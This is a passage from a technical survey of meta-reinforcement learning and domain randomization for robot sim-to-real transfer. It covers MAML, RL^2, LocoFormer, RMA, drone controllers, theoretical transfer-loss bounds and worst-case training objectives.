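Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, proposed the best-known method of the first type, MAML. It looks for starting weights from which one or a few ordinary learning steps lead to a good policy. With $J(\theta, c)$ for the expected return of a policy with weights $\theta$ in context $c$, the inner loop takes a gradient step, which shifts the weights in the direction that raises the return fastest:

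$$\theta'_c = \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta, c).$$

The outer loop then changes the starting weights to improve the return after that step, summed over a batch of simulated machines:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta\,\nabla_\theta \sum_{c} J(\theta'_c,\, c).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. Domain randomization would improve $J(\theta, c)$ itself, the return before any adaptation. MAML can start from a worse policy if that policy improves quickly with adaptation. The outer gradient must pass through the inner one, which adds computation during training but not on the robot.

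The robot does have to supply rewards, because the program estimates the inner gradient from complete episodes and their returns. Each further step needs new episodes from the updated policy. Arndt, Hazara and colleagues tried this in *Meta Reinforcement Learning for Sim-to-real Domain Adaptation* (2019) with an industrial arm that used a floorball stick to shoot a hockey puck at a target. The policy chose only two numbers, which roughly controlled the angle and strength of the swing, and a separate network turned them into a safe arm movement. A ceiling camera measured where the puck stopped. The program updated the policy after every 16 shots, for a total of four updates. The experimenters repeated the run three times with each of two pucks.

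For comparison, the experimenters applied the same updates to a policy trained with domain randomization. That policy shot better before any adaptation, as expected, because domain randomization optimizes performance without adaptation, while MAML optimizes performance after it. But some updates improved its shooting and others made it worse, and the experimenters had to stop one run because the policy had begun to output unsuitable swings. The MAML policy improved or levelled off. The comparison favoured MAML somewhat, because both policies used a step size learned for the MAML policy.

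Legged robots are harder because small differences in how a foot lands can change a whole run, which makes the gradient estimates unreliable. Policy-gradient methods add to the noise because they need some randomness in the policy's actions to explore. In *Rapidly Adaptable Legged Robots via Evolutionary Meta-Learning*, Song, Yang and colleagues therefore replaced both gradients with trial and error on the policy's weights. Their robot was the Minitaur, a small four-legged machine.

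The inner loop, which they call batch hill-climbing, starts from weights $\theta^{(q)}$ and draws $P$ random changes $g_1, \dots, g_P$. The robot walks once with each altered set of weights, and the algorithm keeps whichever set scored best:

$$\theta^{(q+1)} = \arg\max_{\theta'}\ \tilde{J}(\theta', c), \qquad \theta' \in \{\theta^{(q)},\ \theta^{(q)} + \alpha g_1,\ \dots,\ \theta^{(q)} + \alpha g_P\},$$

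where $\tilde J$ is the return from a single noisy run. Five rounds of ten candidates make 50 runs. Bad luck does limited harm here, because a candidate that falls by accident merely drops out of the comparison.

The outer loop works in simulation with the same kind of random change. With $U(\theta, c)$ for the weights that hill-climbing reaches from $\theta$ on machine $c$, and $\sigma$ for the size of the change, it computes

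$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\beta}{2\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[J\big(U(\theta + \sigma g_i, c_i), c_i\big) - J\big(U(\theta - \sigma g_i, c_i), c_i\big)\Big]\, g_i.$$

The algorithm tries each random change to the starting weights in both directions, lets both versions adapt, and moves the starting weights towards the version that ends up better. It is called ES-MAML, after the evolution strategies it uses.

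Song and colleagues trained the policy in simulation and tested it on the real Minitaur under two changes. In one, they lowered the supply voltage from 16.8 to 10 volts and fixed a 500-gram weight to the robot's right side. Training had covered only 14.8 to 16.8 volts and had never shifted the centre of mass. In the other, they replaced the rubber feet with tennis balls, which made the robot slip constantly. They used motion capture to track the robot and calculate its reward.

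With the low voltage and the extra weight, the robot at first veered to the right. After 50 runs, or 150 seconds of walking, its return had doubled and it walked much straighter. It also walked further on the tennis balls. In *Exploring Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Robotics*, Song and Yang (2020) compare this with training from scratch, which took roughly 90,000 simulated runs on an easier task without noise. Before adaptation, the policy did about as well as one trained with domain randomization, and afterwards it did clearly better. The gradient version of MAML, which also had 50 runs, didn't improve with the low voltage and got worse on the tennis balls.

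The comparison with domain randomization has a weakness. On the real robot, Song and colleagues used a domain-randomized policy trained with evolution strategies. In their simulations, the one trained with policy gradients did very well, better than gradient MAML even after MAML had adapted. The hardware results show that the Minitaur could improve itself in under three minutes, but not how it would have compared with the best fixed policy.

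Kumar and colleagues object to any method that needs minutes of data from the new situation. A robot that can't yet walk on rocks will fall often while it collects that data. They think the robot has to adapt within fractions of a second, during its first attempt.

### Learning inside the network's memory

A recurrent network can adapt that quickly, since it updates an internal memory at every step. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL$^2$*, used this memory as the inner loop. At each step the network combines its previous memory $m_{t-1}$ with the current state, its last action and the last reward, and then chooses an action:

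$$m_t = g_\theta(m_{t-1},\, s_t,\, a_{t-1},\, r_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid m_t).$$

The weights $\theta$ stay fixed for a lifetime of several episodes, and the memory carries over from one episode to the next. The outer loop updates the weights only after the lifetime ends, using an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. The paper's subtitle, *Fast Reinforcement Learning via Slow Reinforcement Learning*, refers to the fast learning that happens in memory on each machine and the slow training of the weights across machines.

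*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the objective covers all the episodes of a lifetime, so a policy that identifies the machine early collects more reward in the later ones. Training therefore favours useful experiments, and nobody has to design the exploration or add a separate term for it to the objective.

This approach needs no weight updates on the real machine. It needs rewards there only if the network takes them as input. The network must have them when the task itself is unknown, but past states and actions can be enough if only the physics varies.

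Such a network is hard to train. Eschmann and colleagues first tried to train one recurrent policy directly on many drones and saw no sign of convergence. Kumar and colleagues tried a single network that took the recent history as input and got unnatural gaits and poor performance. The method may need more computation, or a different network, than either group used.

Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), of the robotics company Skild AI, supplied both in *LocoFormer*. They trained one policy on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some of them on wheels. The policy is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, which looks back over a stored sequence instead of compressing it into a fixed-size memory. In one configuration it can look back about 18 seconds, while most walking controllers use a few hundred milliseconds. The policy also keeps the stored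 sequence after a fall, so it can use information from a failed attempt in the next one. In training, each simulated robot had a random amount of time to practise before a final attempt.

Liu and colleagues tested LocoFormer in simulation on models of ten commercial and research robots that it had not trained on. They scored it by the distance covered towards a goal, scaled from 0 to 1. LocoFormer averaged 0.96 with no practice and 0.98 after five seconds of practice, while policies trained separately for each robot averaged 0.99. A recurrent network of an older type, trained in the same setting, reached 0.37. Another transformer, which received a description of the robot's body but had a short memory, reached 0.78. Practice helped LocoFormer most on a two-legged robot without ankles, where its score rose from 0.87 to 0.96.

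The policy adapted on real robots without rewards or weight updates. When the experimenters locked one knee of a walking four-legged robot, it tipped forwards, then shifted its weight back and walked on three legs after two or three seconds. A robot balancing on two legs with a single point of support fell at the first attempt and walked steadily on the third. When the experimenters locked the wheels of a rolling robot, it began to step. Liu and colleagues give no success rates for these demonstrations, so the numerical evidence comes from simulation.

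### Estimating the context

A designer can also split the problem in two: estimate the context from the history, then act on the estimate. Probability theory gives the ideal version. The agent starts with the prior $p(c)$ and updates its belief $b_t$ after every step by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(c)\ \propto\ b_t(c)\; P(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t, c).$$

A context gains weight in the belief if it made the observed outcome likely. Beck and colleagues explain that the belief contains everything in the history that matters for the decision. A policy that receives the current state and the belief therefore needs no other memory, and the best such policy explores optimally. When the state includes the belief, the decision problem is called a Bayes-adaptive MDP.

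Computing an exact belief over dozens of continuous parameters usually takes too much computation, so researchers train networks to approximate it. VariBAD, by Zintgraf and colleagues, is one of two methods from 2019 that later work followed. It uses a recurrent network to turn the history into the mean and variance of a short vector that represents the context. Training adjusts this network so that a second network can predict the episode's transitions and rewards from the vector. The estimate is updated at every step, and the policy receives both the mean and the variance, so it can act differently when the estimate is uncertain.

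PEARL, by Rakelly and colleagues, randomly samples one vector from its current belief about the machine, acts for a whole episode as if that vector were correct, and then updates the belief. Adapting to a new machine takes several episodes, but PEARL can reuse old data in training, so meta-training needs less new data. Both methods take rewards as inputs, and neither changes its weights on the new machine.

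Teacher-student training is simpler, and it exploits the fact that a simulator contains the true context. Kumar and colleagues introduced a version called Rapid Motor Adaptation, or RMA, for a 12-kilogram four-legged robot. Training has two phases. In the first, the program gives the policy the true context $e_t$, a list of 17 numbers that describe the load and its position, the strength of each motor, the friction and the height of the ground. An encoder network $\mu$ compresses the list to eight numbers, and the policy acts on them:

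$$z_t = \mu(e_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t,\, a_{t-1},\, z_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the robot's state. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together. In the second phase, a student network $\phi$ learns to produce the same eight numbers from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second:

$$\hat z_t = \phi(x_{t-50:t-1},\, a_{t-50:t-1}), \qquad \text{minimising } \lVert \hat z_t - z_t \rVert^2.$$

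During this phase, the policy controls the simulated robot using the student's own estimates, which are random at first. If it used the true values, the student would train only on good walking and never on the stumbles that its own errors cause. On the real robot, the student refreshes its estimate ten times a second and the policy acts a hundred times a second, without rewards, practice runs or weight updates.

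Kumar and colleagues compared six controllers in simulation, over ranges of friction, load and motor strength slightly wider than those in training.

| Controller | Success rate | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on the true context, with the estimator switched off | 52.1% | 1.15 m |
| Search for a good encoding, using test runs | 41.7% | 0.95 m |
| Estimate of the 17 physical parameters themselves | 56.5% | 1.17 m |
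| Domain randomization without memory | 62.4% | 1.13 m |
| RMA | 73.5% | 1.34 m |
| Teacher with the true context | 76.2% | 1.35 m |

RMA closed about four fifths of the gap between domain randomization and the teacher. Estimating the physical parameters did worse than estimating nothing, which supports the view that a policy needs only the effect of the physics on its behaviour. However, the test suited fast adaptation because the simulator redrew the physical parameters about once a second on average, which let a half-second estimator keep up but was too often for the search over test runs.

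On the real robot, RMA crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs and descended a hiking trail's steps in 70%, though training had included no stairs. It never failed on sand, mud or tall grass. It also carried up to 12 kilograms, twice the heaviest load in training, with a high success rate. To avoid damaging the robot, Kumar and colleagues compared RMA on hardware only with the manufacturer's controller and with their own policy without the estimator. That policy is a weak baseline, because it did worse than domain randomization in simulation. The evidence that RMA beats domain randomization therefore comes only from simulation (73.5% against 62.4%).

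Eschmann and colleagues took the teacher-student idea further in 2025, after their direct training had failed. They drew 1,000 simulated drones at random and trained a separate teacher for each, which took 34 hours on a laptop. A single recurrent student then flew all 1,000 drones and learned to reproduce the motor command that each drone's own teacher would have given:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert\, \pi_\theta(o_{0:t},\, a_{0:t-1}) - \pi_c(s_t)\, \big\rVert^2.$$

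Here $\pi_c$ is the teacher for drone $c$, and the student sees only past observations $o$ and its own past actions. Unlike RMA's student, it is not given context values to match, but it learned them anyway. A linear formula could predict a drone's thrust-to-weight ratio from the student's internal memory with an $R^2$ of 0.949, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

The finished policy has only 2,084 parameters, so it can run on the smallest drones' own processors. Eschmann and colleagues flew it on ten real drones that weighed from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms and had different motors, propellers and control software. When one small drone flew a fast figure of eight, its root-mean-square distance from the intended path was 0.19 metres. A policy trained specifically for that drone achieved 0.17 metres, and two other specialised policies achieved 0.23 and 0.25. The general policy also recovered when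 the experimenters switched it on in mid-air at 4.5 metres per second, with its memory empty.

Unlike RL$^2$, teacher-student training gives the policy no incentive to probe for the context. The teacher is given the context, so it never needs to find anything out, and the student learns by copying the teacher. On the two floors, one teacher would start fast and the other slowly. Before the first step, the student can't tell which to copy, so it minimizes squared error by outputting a weighted average of their commands, which may not produce a workable gait. This drawback probably matters little for walking and flying, because ordinary motion reveals a lot about the machine. It would matter more where the robot has to do something unusual to get the information it needs.

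### When the machine is unfamiliar

The main objection to estimators is that they learn only from simulated histories. RMA's training rule makes $\hat z_t$ accurate on histories that the simulator can produce. For any other history, the network still outputs eight numbers, and the policy acts on them even though they are meaningless, because nothing marks them as such. A robust policy has no guarantee outside its training set either, but it doesn't depend on an estimate. A wrong estimate can make an adaptive policy behave much worse than a cautious one would, as happened with the adaptive robots when the grippy floor became slippery.

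Eschmann and colleagues saw a similar problem when some of their drones bobbed slowly up and down. They suspect that the velocity signal arrived late, because a delay of 10 to 30 milliseconds reproduced the bobbing in simulation. The student seems to estimate motor strength from changes in velocity, and it was trained without this delay. They concluded that such delays hurt transfer more than errors in the drones' physical parameters did.

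The objection applies less to methods that change the weights, because they score each change by its reward on the actual machine. Hill-climbing found a better gait for the Minitaur even though its 10-volt supply was far below any voltage in its training. However, these methods need dozens of runs, and the robot may fall in any of them.

Defenders of estimators reply that engineers should widen the training range until it includes nearly every real machine. Kumar and colleagues say that training should cover whatever the robot will meet. Eschmann and colleagues designed their training distribution to include almost any realistic drone. The wider range would make a memoryless policy more cautious, but judging by the 2-centimetre figure, it has a much smaller effect on a policy that can tell the machines apart.

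Training on a wide range of machines also seems to help somewhat with machines outside that range. When Liu and colleagues doubled the ranges of their simulated robots' physical parameters, LocoFormer's robots stayed upright for longer the more time they had to adapt. The drone policy, trained on thrust-to-weight ratios up to 5, could still fly a simulated drone with a ratio of 12, though with a large error in height. When Eschmann and colleagues capped that drone's thrust to bring the ratio down to 5, it tracked its path very well. They infer that training on a wider range would remove the error, but the test supports this only indirectly because they changed the drone, not the training.

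Training on a wider range of machines has practical limits. Training LocoFormer took about 500 times as much computation as training a policy for one robot, and people had to design the generator that produced its 100,000 robots. No range can cover effects that the simulator leaves out, and GRAM relies on worst-case protection instead for machines unlike those in training.

In Arndt and colleagues' experiments, the real puck moved in directions that the simulator didn't predict, probably because the blade bent and the surface was uneven. They let the simulated friction differ between the two directions of the surface instead of modelling either effect. The policy adapted to the real pucks, but they didn't test how much the direction-dependent friction helped, and they leave open whether varying one parameter can generally make up for errors in another.

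## The case that the two are one problem: randomized training with memory is meta-learning

Defenders of estimators use domain randomization to cover a wide range of machines, and engineers usually class it as a robustness method. Eschmann (2021), who later led the RAPTOR drone project, argues in the master's thesis *Partially Unsupervised Deep Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that domain randomization becomes meta-RL as soon as the policy has memory.

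### One objective under two names

Chen and colleagues describe domain randomization as a latent MDP, which is a set of MDPs with the same states and actions. For each episode, the simulator draws one MDP from the set with distribution $p$ and does not reveal which one it drew. Training maximises the average return over the draws. If policies can depend on history, the best one will generally use its history to infer which MDP it is in.

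Meta-RL also averages over machines drawn from $p$. It averages the return that an adaptation procedure collects during a lifetime on one machine. If a lifetime is a single episode, every reward counts toward the return, and the procedure stores what it learns in a recurrent memory, then the procedure is a history-dependent policy and the two objectives are the same. Longer lifetimes also fit if each is treated as one long episode in which the machine occasionally returns to a starting position, as Beck and colleagues do. RL$^2$ trains on lifetimes in this form.

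The match fails when early episodes don't count. MAML, for instance, can accept a poor first episode that domain randomization would penalise.

Eschmann reaches the same conclusion by asking what a policy loses without memory. When the context is hidden, the current state and action no longer contain everything that helps to predict the next state. With $h_t$ for the history so far,

$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, h_t) = \sum_{c} P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, c)\; P(c \mid h_t).$$

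The second factor depends on the past, so the problem isn't Markov from the policy's point of view, and the optimality proofs of standard algorithms such as Q-learning don't apply. A memoryless policy can then be optimal only if one behaviour suits every context. Eschmann thinks such policies have worked in practice because engineers used narrow ranges. For example, a controller that pushes a weight to a target needs about the same force for any weight in a narrow range. His counterexample is a hidden switch that reverses every command, like the motor of unknown wiring.

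The thesis also cites earlier work that connects the two lines of research. Researchers at OpenAI trained a recurrent policy to manipulate a Rubik's cube with a robotic hand, widening the range of simulated physics whenever the policy reached a set level of performance. They used randomization to get the policy to transfer to the real hand, and found that the policy also adapted to each simulated hand during the episode, which they called emergent meta-learning.

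So far this joins meta-learning to domain randomization, but not yet to robust training in the strict sense.

### Acting on a belief

The best policy doesn't need the full history if it has the current state and a belief about the machine, and a Bayes-adaptive MDP includes both in its state. Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, work out the case where the agent knows a finite list of candidate systems and the real one is on it. With $n$ steps left, belief $b$, and $b'$ for the belief after a Bayes update, the Bellman equation becomes

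$$V_n(s, b) = \max_{a}\ \sum_{c} b(c) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a, c)\,\big[\, r(s,a,c) + V_{n-1}(s', b')\,\big].$$

(Arumugam and Singh keep the reward the same in every system. Here it can depend on the context, as it does on the two floors.)

Each action changes both the state and the belief, so an action that earns less now can still be the best choice if it leads to a more useful belief. In the version of the two-floor example where the slow gait earns 4 on either floor, walking slowly reveals nothing about the floor. If the floors are equally likely, a fast step earns −5 on average, against 4 for a slow one. But over ten steps, a robot that starts fast and adapts averages 58, while one that always walks slowly earns 40. Over $n$ steps the two strategies average $7n - 12$ and $4n$, so starting fast is better only if more than four steps remain. The equation accounts for both the reward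 lost on the first step and the reward gained later from knowing the floor.

A policy that solves this equation is called Bayes-optimal. Arumugam and Singh observe that it tends to earn less reward than the best policy for the true system, because it uses some steps to gather information. The two policies coincide once the Bayes-optimal policy's belief has settled on one system. Arumugam and Singh call the worst-case number of steps before this happens the information horizon. In the original two-floor example, the horizon is one step, because either gait reveals the floor.

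Most problems are too large to solve exactly, because the planner would have to cover every combination of state and belief. With a hundred candidate systems, each belief consists of a hundred probabilities. *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) describes a common shortcut, which is to hold the belief fixed during planning and so merge the candidates into one averaged system. If the two floors are equally likely, the averaged system gives a reward of −5 for every fast step and 4 for every slow one. A planner using this system would walk slowly for the whole episode and never find out which floor it was on. To compensate, *EUBRL* replaces part of the estimated reward with a measure of the agent's uncertainty where that uncertainty is high.

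RL$^2$ approximates the Bayes-optimal policy in another way. Beck and colleagues point out that it needs only samples from the prior, not an explicit formula for it, and a randomized simulator supplies those samples. Whether a network learns anything like a belief has to be tested by experiment. Eschmann trained one to summarise the motion of simulated pendulums as a short vector. Before it received any data, the network gave the same vector for every pendulum. As data came in, the vectors separated into a distinct region for each pendulum, much as a belief would sharpen.

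### From the average to a single machine

A policy that is best on average could still perform terribly on the one real machine an engineer has. Chen and colleagues bound how badly it can perform there with a short lemma.

Write $\ell(\pi, c)$ for the transfer loss of policy $\pi$ on the system with context $c$. Suppose that some policy $\hat\pi$ loses at most $C$ on every system in the set, and let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the best average return. The best possible return on each system is a fixed number, so maximising the average return is the same as minimising the average transfer loss. The average loss of $\pi^*$ therefore can't exceed that of $\hat\pi$:

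$$\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ell(\pi^*, c)\ \le\ \sum_{c} p(c)\,\ell(\hat\pi, c)\ \le\ C.$$

No transfer loss is negative, because no policy beats the best one. The term for the real system $c^*$ is thus no larger than the whole sum, and dividing by its probability gives

$$\ell(\pi^*, c^*)\ \le\ \frac{C}{p(c^*)}.$$

Chen and colleagues state the lemma for $M$ equally likely systems, where the bound is $MC$, but the same argument works for any prior.

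The slow-first policy loses 5 on the grippy floor and nothing on the slippery one, so $C = 5$. The slippery floor has probability 0.1, which gives a bound of 50. The fast-first policy, which has the best average, actually loses 24 on the slippery floor.

The lemma also holds if the search covers only memoryless policies, but the losses are then larger and grow with the length of the walk. Among the fixed gaits, always slow has the smallest worst-case loss, which is 50 on the grippy floor. The bound for the slippery floor is then 500, and always fast loses 240 there. Over $n$ steps, always slow loses $5n$ on the grippy floor and always fast loses $24n$ on the slippery one, whereas with memory the losses stay at 5 and 24 however long the robot walks.

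This is the formal link between average-case and worst-case training. A robust method that minimised the worst-case transfer loss directly (Rigter's minimax regret) could guarantee $C$. Average-case training guarantees $C$ divided by a probability, without anyone having to find $\hat\pi$ or know what it does. This guarantee limits the transfer loss but not the return, so a policy could meet it and still earn only 16 on the slippery floor, where a more cautious policy would have earned 40. The guarantee also weakens as the real machine becomes rarer in training, which is one reason to fit the training distribution to measurements.

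### How the loss grows with the length of a run

Chen and colleagues use the lemma to find out how transfer loss grows with $H$, which from here on means the number of steps in a run. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, so no policy can lose more than $H$. If the loss is proportional to $H$, the policy's ignorance reduces its reward by the same average amount per step, however long the run. If the loss grows more slowly than $H$, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as runs get longer.

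Chen and colleagues' theorems rest on strong assumptions. The real system must belong to the set of systems that the simulator randomizes over. They justify this by noting that engineers calibrate their simulators before randomizing them, but calibration can't add an effect that the simulator leaves out. The optimiser must also find the best history-dependent policy for a uniform distribution over the set, with as much simulated data as it needs and no real data.

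The systems must also be recoverable, meaning that from any state, some policy can reach any other state within $D$ steps on average. $D$ is called the diameter.

The most favourable result is for a finite set of $M$ distinguishable systems, meaning that for every pair there is at least one state and action where the probabilities of the next state differ by a total of $\delta$ or more. Because of the lemma, Chen and colleagues need only construct one good policy by hand, and theirs works by elimination. It picks two candidate systems, finds the state and action where they differ most, tries that action there many times, and discards the candidate that fits the results less well. The true dynamics are unknown, so the route to the chosen state is unknown too. The policy therefore follows each candidate's fastest route in turn, for $2D$ steps each, and the route for the true system reaches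 the state at least half the time. After at most $M - 1$ eliminations one candidate remains, and the policy acts optimally for that candidate until the run ends.

With $S$ for the number of states, the elimination policy loses at most on the order of $DM^2 \log(MH)\log^2(SMH/\delta)/\delta^4$. The lemma adds a factor of $M$, so the policy from domain randomization loses at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{D M^3 \log(MH)\,\log^2(SMH/\delta)}{\delta^4}\right).$$

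The length of the run appears only inside logarithms. Nearly all the loss comes from identifying the machine, and a longer run adds very little after that.

If some systems are almost identical, elimination may never finish, and it doesn't need to. For this case Chen and colleagues construct an optimistic policy. It assumes that the real machine is the candidate with the highest achievable reward per step, and behaves accordingly until the observations depart from that candidate's predictions by more than chance would explain. Then it drops the candidate and moves to the next best. While a candidate survives, the machine earns roughly what the candidate promised, and that is at least as much as the real system allows. The policy can end the run without knowing which machine it controlled. With the factor from the lemma, the bound is

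$$O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}\right).$$

Apart from the logarithm, a run four times as long has twice the total loss and half the loss per step.

No method can improve on the square root in general. For any history-dependent policy, Chen and colleagues show that there is a set of $M$ recoverable systems, one of them real, on which the policy loses at least on the order of $\sqrt{DMH}$. The simplest example is a row of $M$ levers that each pay out half the time, except for one that pays slightly more often. If its advantage is about $\sqrt{M/H}$, then $H$ pulls are too few to find it reliably, and a policy that misses it loses about $\sqrt{MH}$ over the run. This is consistent with the logarithmic bound, which holds $\delta$ fixed, because here the difference between the systems shrinks as the run gets longer.

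The upper and lower bounds match only in their dependence on $H$, and the upper bound grows much faster with the number of systems and the diameter. With ten systems, a diameter of 10 and the unstated constant set to 1, the square-root bound falls below $H$ only after about 1.7 million steps, or more than 18 hours at 25 decisions a second. Peng and colleagues' arm had about four seconds to push its puck. The theorems explain well why memory stops the loss from growing in proportion to the run's length, but they don't explain why short tasks succeed.

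### The weight of training near the real machine

Engineers usually draw friction and mass from continuous ranges. The chance of drawing the real machine's exact values is then zero, and $C/p(c^*)$ is useless. Chen and colleagues replace the single system with a neighbourhood, all the systems within a distance $\epsilon$ of the real one. They assume that inside it the trained policy's return changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two systems. The bound becomes

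$$O\!\left(\frac{D\sqrt{d\,H\log(H\,N)}}{p(\text{within } \epsilon \text{ of } c^*)} + L\epsilon\right),$$

where $d$ and $N$ measure how varied the set is. ($d$ is the eluder dimension, roughly the number of observations that can each reveal something the earlier ones didn't. $N$ counts how many representative systems would approximate the whole set.) A larger $\epsilon$ increases the probability in the denominator but also the second term, since systems further away tell us less about the real one.

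That probability can be tiny. Suppose the simulator draws each parameter independently and uniformly, and a neighbourhood spans a tenth of each range. With three parameters, the neighbourhood contains a thousandth of the training distribution, which multiplies the bound by 1,000. With the 95 parameters of the puck-pushing arm, the factor would be $10^{95}$. If the result is still useful, it is because the distance can ignore parameters that hardly affect the return. Perhaps only a handful of the 95 mattered much, but the theorem doesn't identify them.

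A small example from Chen and colleagues shows that the condition is necessary. An agent repeatedly chooses between two actions in one of $4H + 5$ equally likely systems. The first action always earns 1/2. The second earns 1 in one system and less than 1/4 in all the others. Trying the second action even once loses more than 1/4 in each of those $4H + 4$ systems, for a total above $H + 1$, while the most it could gain in the remaining system is $H/2$. The policy with the best average therefore never tries it. If the real machine is the exceptional system, the policy loses $H/2$, half of what it could have earned. The policy has a memory and every mistake is reversible, but the real machine was too rare in training for checking to improve the average.

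### When a mistake cannot be undone

Being able to recover from mistakes matters even more. Chen and colleagues' example amounts to a robot that faces $M$ one-way doors. In system $i$, door $i$ leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and all the other doors lead to rooms that give none. The robot can't leave a room once it has entered, so it can only guess. With ten doors, it guesses wrong nine times in ten and on average loses nine-tenths of the reward it could have earned.

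These systems are very easy to tell apart, since going through one door shows whether the choice was right. With two-way doors, a policy with memory could try each one in turn, and its loss would depend on the number of doors but not on the length of the run. With one-way doors, the robot learns whether it chose correctly only when it can no longer use the information. No training method would help, because every policy loses on the order of $H$ in at least one of the systems. The lemma still holds, but $C$ is now about as large as the largest possible loss.

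Irreversible mistakes are a problem for learning when the only informative actions are dangerous. Suppose that one fast step on the slippery floor breaks the robot's leg, so it earns no more reward. If walking slowly reveals which floor it is on, the robot can start slowly and lose only 5 on the grippy floor and nothing on the slippery one. If walking slowly reveals nothing, every policy loses an amount proportional to the length of the walk on at least one of the two floors.

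Chen and colleagues call recoverability a natural assumption and give the example of a mechanical arm, which can move from any position to any other in roughly constant time. The assumption suits an arm much better than a drone. Whether it holds for a legged robot depends on what happens when the robot falls. In LocoFormer, a robot that fell on its first attempt walked steadily on its third, because someone could set it upright and the policy kept its memory. Such a reset takes some time but restores recoverability if nothing broke.

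The opening argument for robust training was about a robot that may break during its first few movements, and the theorems do not cover that case. Maximizing average return may even favour a dangerous test when damage seems unlikely, which is why some researchers study risk-averse versions of the Bayes-adaptive problem.

### When training misses the optimum

Everything up to here concerns the best history-dependent policy, and real training may stop well short of it. The proof of the lemma extends easily to this case. If the trained policy's average return is $\eta$ below the optimum, its average transfer loss is at most $C + \eta$, and on the real machine

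$$\ell(\pi, c^*)\ \le\ \frac{C + \eta}{p(c^*)}.$$

Training error is therefore multiplied by the same factor as $C$. An average shortfall of one point across the two floors could mean ten extra points of loss on the slippery one.

Eschmann's experiments suggest that the shortfall can be large. The task was to swing a simulated pendulum upright and hold it there, with a hidden weight and a hidden switch that reversed the commands in some episodes. A policy given the true context learned the task in every variant, and so did one given the output of the separately trained network described above. A recurrent policy that had to learn both the inference and the control by reinforcement learning did no better than a memoryless one, even with longer training. Eschmann repeated the test with another programmer's code, to guard against a mistake in his own, and got equally poor results.

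Together, the network and the policy that used its output form a history-dependent policy. So a good history-dependent policy existed, but direct training failed to find it. Eschmann cautions that different settings might have made the recurrent policy work, and that he could do only six training runs of it.

Besides memory, the learning algorithm can be a source of difficulty. PPO, a widely used algorithm, failed on the pendulum even when Eschmann told the policy whether its commands were reversed, while another, SAC, succeeded with a sixth of the data. Eschmann recounts that Duan and colleagues had seen a related problem with RL$^2$. Their network was better at choosing between slot machines when it learned to copy a near-optimal algorithm than when it was trained with reinforcement learning, so it was capable of better behaviour than reinforcement learning had produced.

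RMA and RAPTOR use teacher-student training to avoid this difficulty, but that training does not reward the student for taking actions that reveal the context, so the student may perform worse than the Bayes-optimal policy.

An engineer can still check a trained policy without knowing the optimum. If a separate specialist policy has learned to control each simulated system nearly perfectly, the average transfer loss is the specialists' average return minus the trained policy's. Dividing this loss by $p(c^*)$ bounds the loss on the real machine, by the same argument as before. On the two floors, the specialists average 94 and fast first averages 91.6, a difference of 2.4. Dividing by 0.1 gives 24, which is exactly the loss on the slippery floor because fast first loses nothing on the other one. RAPTOR's 1,000 teachers would allow a check of this kind. With 1,000 equally likely drones, though,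 the multiplier is 1,000, so a policy with an average loss of only 0.1% of the possible return could still fail completely on one of them.

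## Combining them in the objective: adaptive policies trained for the hardest machines

Average-case training gives little weight to rare machines, so an engineer whose real robot resembles one of them may get a poor policy. One remedy is to keep the policy's memory and change only the training objective. The policy still infers the context as it runs, but training concentrates on the machines where it performs badly.

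### What counts as the worst case

The simplest objective of this kind is max-min, which maximises the return on the worst context. Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai introduced it to meta-learning in 2020 with task-robust MAML, which optimises the starting weights for performance after adaptation on the hardest task (the usual meta-learning term for a context). Minimax regret minimises the largest transfer loss, and CVaR maximises the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of contexts.

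The robot on two floors shows how these criteria differ. The slippery floor has probability 0.1 and gives every policy its lower return. If $\alpha$ is at least 0.1, the worst fraction therefore contains all of the slippery floor's probability, and the grippy floor makes up the rest. With $G$ and $S$ for a policy's returns on the two floors,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{0.1\,S + (\alpha - 0.1)\,G}{\alpha}.$$

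| Policy | Worst return | Worst transfer loss | CVaR, $\alpha = 0.8$ | CVaR, $\alpha = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | −200 | 240 | 62.5 | −50 |
| Always slow | 40 | 50 | 48.8 | 45 |
| Fast first, then adapt | 16 | 24 | 89.5 | 58 |
| Slow first, then adapt | 40 | 5 | 88.1 | 67.5 |

Max-min ranks "always slow" and "slow first" equally, so it does not reward adapting. Minimax regret clearly separates the two. CVaR also separates them unless $\alpha$ is 0.1 or less, when it counts only the slippery floor.

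For the two adaptive policies, the formula gives $100 - 8.4/\alpha$ for fast first and $95 - 5.5/\alpha$ for slow first. They are equal when $5 = 2.9/\alpha$, or $\alpha = 0.58$. CVaR selects fast first above that value and slow first below it. The choice between the two fixed gaits switches at the same $\alpha$.

The choice of criterion matters more if the slow gait earns 4 on both floors, because then only a fast step reveals which floor it is. Max-min then selects always slow. Minimax regret selects fast first, whose largest regret is 24, compared with 60 for always slow. CVaR also selects fast first unless $\alpha$ is below 0.14.

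Max-min also fails when one context is hopeless. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of medical treatments where a fatal outcome is sometimes unavoidable. If a robot falls on one particular floor whatever it does, every policy may have the same minimum return, and max-min then doesn't favor policies that do better on the other floors. Minimax regret is unaffected by that floor because no policy could do better there.

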